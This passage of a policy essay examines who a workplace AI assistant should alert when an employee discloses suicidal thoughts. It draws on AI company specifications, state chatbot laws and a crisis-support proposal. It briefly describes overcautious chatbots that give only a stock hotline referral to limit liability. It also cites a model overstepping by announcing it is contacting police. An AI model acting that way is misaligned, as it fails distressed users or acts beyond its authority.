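Dana hasn't mentioned a plan, so whether she is in imminent danger is debatable. Her employer could tell the assistant to refer staff only to HR when they mention personal problems, and argue that HR is a resource that can help. OpenAI probably expects more than a referral to HR, since its examples under the root rule include the 988 lifeline, but the rule does not require the help to come from outside her company.

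OpenAI gives businesses this freedom partly because it expects those that restrict their users too much to lose customers. That works for a shopping chatbot, whose customers can leave. Dana would have to change jobs to change her work assistant, though she can use a personal account on her own phone.

Suppose Dana asks whether HR will see her message. The 2025 Spec tells the model to keep a business's instructions private. But the model shouldn't quietly follow them in a way that misleads the user, unless the business has marked them confidential. Even then, it should normally decline to answer rather than lie. Often it won't have the answer, because access to the conversation depends on the employer's subscription and settings.

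The Spec also discourages a model from contacting people on its own initiative. In another example, a user is frightened by someone hanging around outside her home. The model may advise her to call emergency services, but the Spec marks a reply announcing that the model is contacting the police as "Overstepping". OpenAI's alerts to parents and police come from a separate process with human reviewers.

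#### The October 2026 revision

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. Businesses still direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged, so an employer probably has about as much control over the recipient as before.

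The revision puts more weight on what people meant by their instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Whoever told Dana's assistant to send "wellbeing issues" to HR may have been thinking of back pain and gym discounts. A model that considers intent might conclude the company would not want a suicidal employee sent only to an office closed until morning. But the new text also warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A sensible compromise would be to mention HR, as instructed, and add a crisis line.

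Mowshowitz also reports that the Spec's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. This might discourage a model from passing Dana's words to an outsider, but it would help her much less against her employer, which may already have the right to read the account.

#### Anthropic's constitution

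Anthropic likewise distinguishes its own instructions from those of operators and users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares an operator to a relatively trusted employer, whose instructions Claude should generally follow if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason. An instruction to send personal problems to HR would easily pass that test.

Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also refuse to help with illegal actions against users, including unauthorised data collection.

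An employer could therefore tell Claude not to discuss feelings, but it could not tell Claude to hide the existence of emergency help from someone who might die. It also could not have Claude falsely assure Dana that nobody at work can read the chat. It is less clear whether automatically alerting HR would count as turning Claude against her. The employer would say it wants to help, and in many cases this would be true.

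### What state laws require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have and publish a protocol for suicidal users that includes referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. From July 2027, operators must report to the state each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

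The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. Dana's assistant probably falls within that exception. A lawyer could argue that employees also use it to talk about their lives, so it isn't used "only" for work, but the employer could reply that it supplied a writing tool, not a companion.

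New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, more plainly excludes workplace tools that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity. That wording might even exclude a wellbeing chatbot that a company buys for its staff, because the company could call this an internal purpose. For the companions it covers, the law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and a notice referring the user to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

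Both laws only require operators to direct users to sources of help. They don't require an operator to alert a relative or the police, and they don't stop an employer from adding HR to the list. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws on companion chatbots in 2026.

A 2025 Utah law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy. It generally bars suppliers from sharing what users type, or their identifiable health information, with third parties, with exceptions such as a health provider's request made with the user's consent. If Dana's employer bought her a wellbeing chatbot in Utah, the vendor would probably have to keep her words from the employer. Of these laws, Utah's does the most to control who receives a disclosure, but it would not cover a general assistant for drafting emails.

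So the tool Dana used is the one these statutes are least likely to cover. Legislators were mainly worried about lonely people, especially children, growing attached to AI companions. They could easily make workplace assistants subject to the duty to refer suicidal users, since most models already make such referrals. Deciding what an employer may do with what a user discloses would be much harder.

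### Crisis support that gives the user more control

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* that some chatbots respond to crises in ways that protect their developers from lawsuits, for example by refusing to say anything beyond a standard hotline referral. A teenager describing her distress for the first time might take such a reply as a rejection and not try again with anyone.

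One proposal would model the chatbot on "community helpers", also called gatekeepers. These are teachers, religious leaders and other people without clinical training who learn to recognise a crisis, calm the person and connect them with help. A 1971 article quoted in the proposal describes a philosophy that opposes formal referral as a standard procedure. Helpers instead look for the routes that troubled people in their community already use.

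A chatbot following this model would ask Dana directly how much danger she is in and respond in proportion. It would then work out with her whom she could realistically contact, and keep supporting her while she reached out. It might help her write a safety plan or rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would be open about privacy and its limitations, tell her that trained humans are more reliable, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if she objected. Kaveladze and colleagues intend this model for adults and older teenagers, and want stricter safeguards for younger children.

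The approach would help the chatbot choose a recipient, because it would find out what is wrong with the obvious one. If it suggested HR and asked Dana what she thought, she could say that her manager has lunch with the head of HR every Friday.

To make developers less defensive, Kaveladze and colleagues suggest combining independent audits with a legal safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they can show they follow agreed design guidelines. Without the audits, a company could write an excellent protocol, run a detector that misses most users in crisis, and still claim the protection. Bereaved families could also lose some of their ability to sue, which has been one of the stronger pressures on these companies.

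The proposal has not been tested in practice. Half of its 14 authors work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and two work for LivingWorks, which sells suicide prevention training. They disclose these ties, and the idea may still be right, but a safe harbour would benefit Microsoft directly.

If the assistant followed this proposal on Dana's work account, the longer and warmer conversation would leave a more revealing record for anyone at her company who can open it. Asking about her plans and past treatment might also count as a medical inquiry by her employer under US law. The community helper model would suit her well on a private service, but on her work account the assistant might do better to start by suggesting that she move the conversation elsewhere.

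### Eight candidate rules

Employers and developers could adopt the following rules without waiting for new laws. Each has drawbacks, and several can conflict in a single case.

#### Before anyone is in distress

*The assistant should name the recipient before the user confides.* EAP counsellors explain the limits of confidentiality at the start, and an assistant could do the same in two sentences, such as "Your employer can read this conversation. For private support, you can call this number from your own phone." The employer should write the notice, since the model may not know who has access. Some people will read it and say nothing. A vaguer notice might bring more people to help, but only until employees learned who was reading. If an honest notice frightens people away, the employer has chosen the wrong recipient.

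An employee will have forgotten a notice from her first week at work by the time she needs it. The assistant could repeat it at the first sign of a personal problem, before asking any questions. Dana would see it only after sending her first message, but she could still use it to decide whether to send a second.

*The user should be able to choose in advance.* Dana knows that her sister is kind and her manager isn't, and a default can't account for that. OpenAI's Trusted Contact works this way for personal accounts. An employer could do something similar when it collects emergency contacts, and the UK's data protection regulator has suggested letting staff name a different person for mental health emergencies. If the employer asks everyone, answering reveals little about an employee's health. The best objection is that the most isolated people will leave the box empty and people with controlling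 partners may fill it in under pressure, so they still need a good default.

*Employees should have an independent route alongside the employer's.* Training can't remove HR's conflict of interest, so employees need someone to call who doesn't answer to the company. Crisis lines are free for the employer, but it would have to pay for counselling. A less obvious drawback is that if five people tell an outside counsellor about the same bully, the company may never see the pattern, and he will go on to bully a sixth. One could reasonably object that a confidential route protects the bully too. The counsellor can reduce this problem by explaining to each caller how to complain, but should not complain on a caller's behalf without consent.

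#### When someone discloses distress

*The recipient should not be anyone implicated in the complaint.* A person Dana accuses should not decide what happens to her, and neither should anyone who reports to that person. The assistant can apply this rule only if it knows who is involved, and many people in distress name nobody, so it could ask, "Is there anyone at work who shouldn't hear about this?" An accused manager loses nothing by being excluded, even if nobody has proved anything against him, because he has no right to receive a colleague's health information. If Dana makes a formal complaint, he should then learn enough of it to answer.

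*An assistant should signpost before notifying.* It can still send an alert after giving Dana a phone number, but it can't take an alert back. Signposting also lets her decide what to say. However, many people never call, and those in the worst state may be least able to. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, had the 988 number. So signposting can't be the only step when someone has begun to act on a plan, but this doesn't justify alerting people about every dark remark.

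*The AI should send only the information the recipient needs for their task.* Paramedics need an address and the name of what Dana has taken, but nothing about her manager. A payroll officer who approves sick leave needs the dates. A sister needs to know that the matter is urgent. If the message says only that Dana is "having a hard time", her sister may not realise this and may not reply until the next afternoon. When the recipient is close to the user and chosen by her, it is better to say plainly that she has talked about suicide, provided that she agreed to this when she named her contact.

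#### After the hand-off

The company should tell the user who received what information, and when. Dana could then correct mistakes, get advice, or at least prepare for the next meeting with her manager. Cheon and colleagues found that no major AI company promised to tell users after a referral to the authorities. The notice might upset Dana or make her stop using the assistant, but she would probably be angrier to hear the news from a colleague. The rule needs an exception for threats, because a man planning an attack might act sooner if he learned that the police were coming. In that case, the company should set a date for telling him, or it may never do so.

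*Care should be separate from employment decisions.* Whoever helps Dana should have no say in her pay, promotion or dismissal. Occupational doctors have long followed a version of this rule. The rule requires at least two people and limits on who opens which file. The person who could fix her workload won't know why it needs fixing, but in most cases they need only the instruction, for example that Dana will report to someone else from Monday.

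The separation can also create a legal risk for the company. If a wellbeing officer knows that Dana is suicidal, a court might decide that the company knows, even though the managers who set her workload do not. The officer therefore needs the authority to request changes without giving the reason, and someone senior has to back those requests.

### Hard cases

People who agree on all eight rules may still disagree about which to drop when they conflict. Some put survival first and accept a loss of privacy, or even of a job, to prevent a death. Others put consent first and let the user decide unless she endangers someone else or can no longer decide. A third group puts the employer's responsibility first, because the organisation that controls the work should know about the harm it causes and the risks it creates. The table gives the recipient each group would probably choose.

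| Case | Survival first | Consent first | Employer's responsibility first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's manager works in HR | Crisis line, with a follow-up call | Whoever Dana picks | A director outside HR |
| A pilot or surgeon is impaired | Someone who can stop the work today | Confidential peer programme | Occupational doctor |
| An employee threatens a colleague | Police and the colleague | Police, if the threat is credible | Company security and police |
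| A small firm has no EAP | Crisis line | The employee's doctor, a friend or a crisis line | The owner, unless implicated |
| A migrant's visa depends on the job | Crisis line or ambulance | Outside counsellor and immigration adviser | HR, with a written promise not to retaliate |
| The user refuses everyone and is in immediate danger | Ambulance | Nobody, as long as she is able to decide | Ambulance, with the employer supplying the address |

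#### Dana's manager works in HR

If the assistant followed an instruction to send wellbeing issues to HR, Dana's message would now go to the man she is complaining about, or to people whose careers depend on him. She might not mention his department, and the assistant may have no staff directory, so this could happen without anyone noticing. That is a good reason not to make HR an automatic recipient at any company.

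She still needs a way to complain about the manager, and a director outside HR, a union or an outside investigator could handle the complaint. The employer's-responsibility position is right that somebody with power should eventually hear about the manager, but that person doesn't need to hear about her suicidal thoughts tonight.

#### A pilot or surgeon discloses impairment

In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Doctors had treated him for depression and signed him off work, but he hid this from the airline. French investigators recommended clearer rules on when doctors should break confidentiality to protect the public. They also recommended support programmes that pilots could use without fearing for their careers.

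Those two recommendations conflict. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 US pilots led by the neurologist William Hoffman, 56% said they had avoided healthcare in some way because they worried about losing their medical certificate. If an assistant reported every depressed pilot to the airline, more of them would probably fly untreated.

The recipient should depend on whether the person is about to do dangerous work. A pilot with two weeks of leave can begin with a peer programme, which European airlines have to provide. But someone has to stop a pilot who says he can't concentrate, is flying at six in the morning and refuses to call in sick. The airline's occupational doctor could take him off the roster by reporting only that he is unfit to fly. The same applies to a surgeon in that state who is due to operate in an hour, because her patient is at risk. Neither case supports reporting Dana, because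 mistakes in her emails can't endanger anyone's life.

#### An employee threatens a colleague

Suppose Dana writes that she is going to stab her manager on Monday. Her complaint implicates him, so one rule would exclude him as a recipient, but he is also in danger and has to know. The minimum information rule resolves most of this conflict. He needs to hear that he may be under threat and should stay away from the office, but not that Dana is suicidal or what she has said about his management.

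The employer is a strong candidate for recipient here, because it can lock a door, move a meeting and keep two people apart. The police should also hear about a credible threat if it meets criteria like those Cheon and colleagues propose. All three positions allow notification without her consent, and differ mainly over how sure the reviewer has to be. The company should still find her a clinician. If the employer only dismisses her, she loses her income and perhaps a reason to hold back, while the manager is no safer walking to his car.

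#### A small firm has no EAP

In a firm of six, the owner may be Dana's manager, the head of HR and the person who can export the assistant's conversations. Such a firm cannot separate care from employment decisions, and excluding anyone implicated could leave nobody, so all the help has to come from outside.

That matters less tonight, when a free crisis line is open, than over the following months, when Dana may need counselling that neither she nor the firm can easily pay for. Small employers can share an external employee assistance programme. The owner could also make the assistant safer at no cost by saying in the notice that the boss can read the conversations.

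#### A migrant worker's visa depends on the employer

In the United States, a skilled worker on an H-1B visa who loses her job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. Seasonal farm workers on H-2A visas often live in employer-provided housing, so they can lose their home as well as their job if they are dismissed. Because HR's power over these workers extends well beyond the job, their fear of it is reasonable.

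Consent and an independent route therefore matter more than usual, but complete secrecy can also harm the user. British employers that sponsor a worker's visa must report her to the government if she misses more than ten working days in a row without permission. If she spends three weeks in hospital and her employer hears nothing, her visa could be at risk. A doctor's note confirming her sick leave would prevent this without mentioning suicide. The survival-first position supports calling an ambulance for her exactly as for a citizen, and this is right because her life matters more than her visa.

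#### The user refuses every recipient while in immediate danger

Suppose Dana writes that she has taken an overdose and wants no crisis line, no sister and no ambulance. In English law, an adult capable of making the decision can refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In 2007 Kerrie Wooltorton, aged 26, took poison, called an ambulance and gave the hospital a letter asking staff to keep her comfortable but not to save her. Her doctors judged her able to decide and did not treat her against her will. She died, and the coroner found that the doctors had acted properly.

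Wooltorton's case, which the consent-first position would cite, supports sending an ambulance to Dana. Wooltorton was in a hospital, where doctors could examine her, talk to her and take advice before accepting her refusal. An assistant has only text from someone who may be drunk, losing consciousness or already having second thoughts. Paramedics can find out by seeing Dana in person, and she can still refuse their help.

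The decision is harder if she has a plan and the means but has not acted. The assistant can ask what she fears about each recipient, offer others, and try to persuade her to put the tablets out of reach. The evidence from Allegheny County is a reason not to force treatment on everyone whose case is doubtful. But if she says she will take the tablets tonight and won't move them, waiting for her to begin would be reckless, and the survival-first position is stronger.

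Somebody also has to know where she is. The AI company may have no address for a work account, while her employer has one on file and can tell whether her badge is still in the building. The employer may then have to receive the alert, even if she doesn't want it to. It could route alerts to a security officer on call at night, who would learn only that an employee needs an ambulance. If the only contact it has given the AI company is an HR mailbox, nobody will read an alert sent at night until morning.
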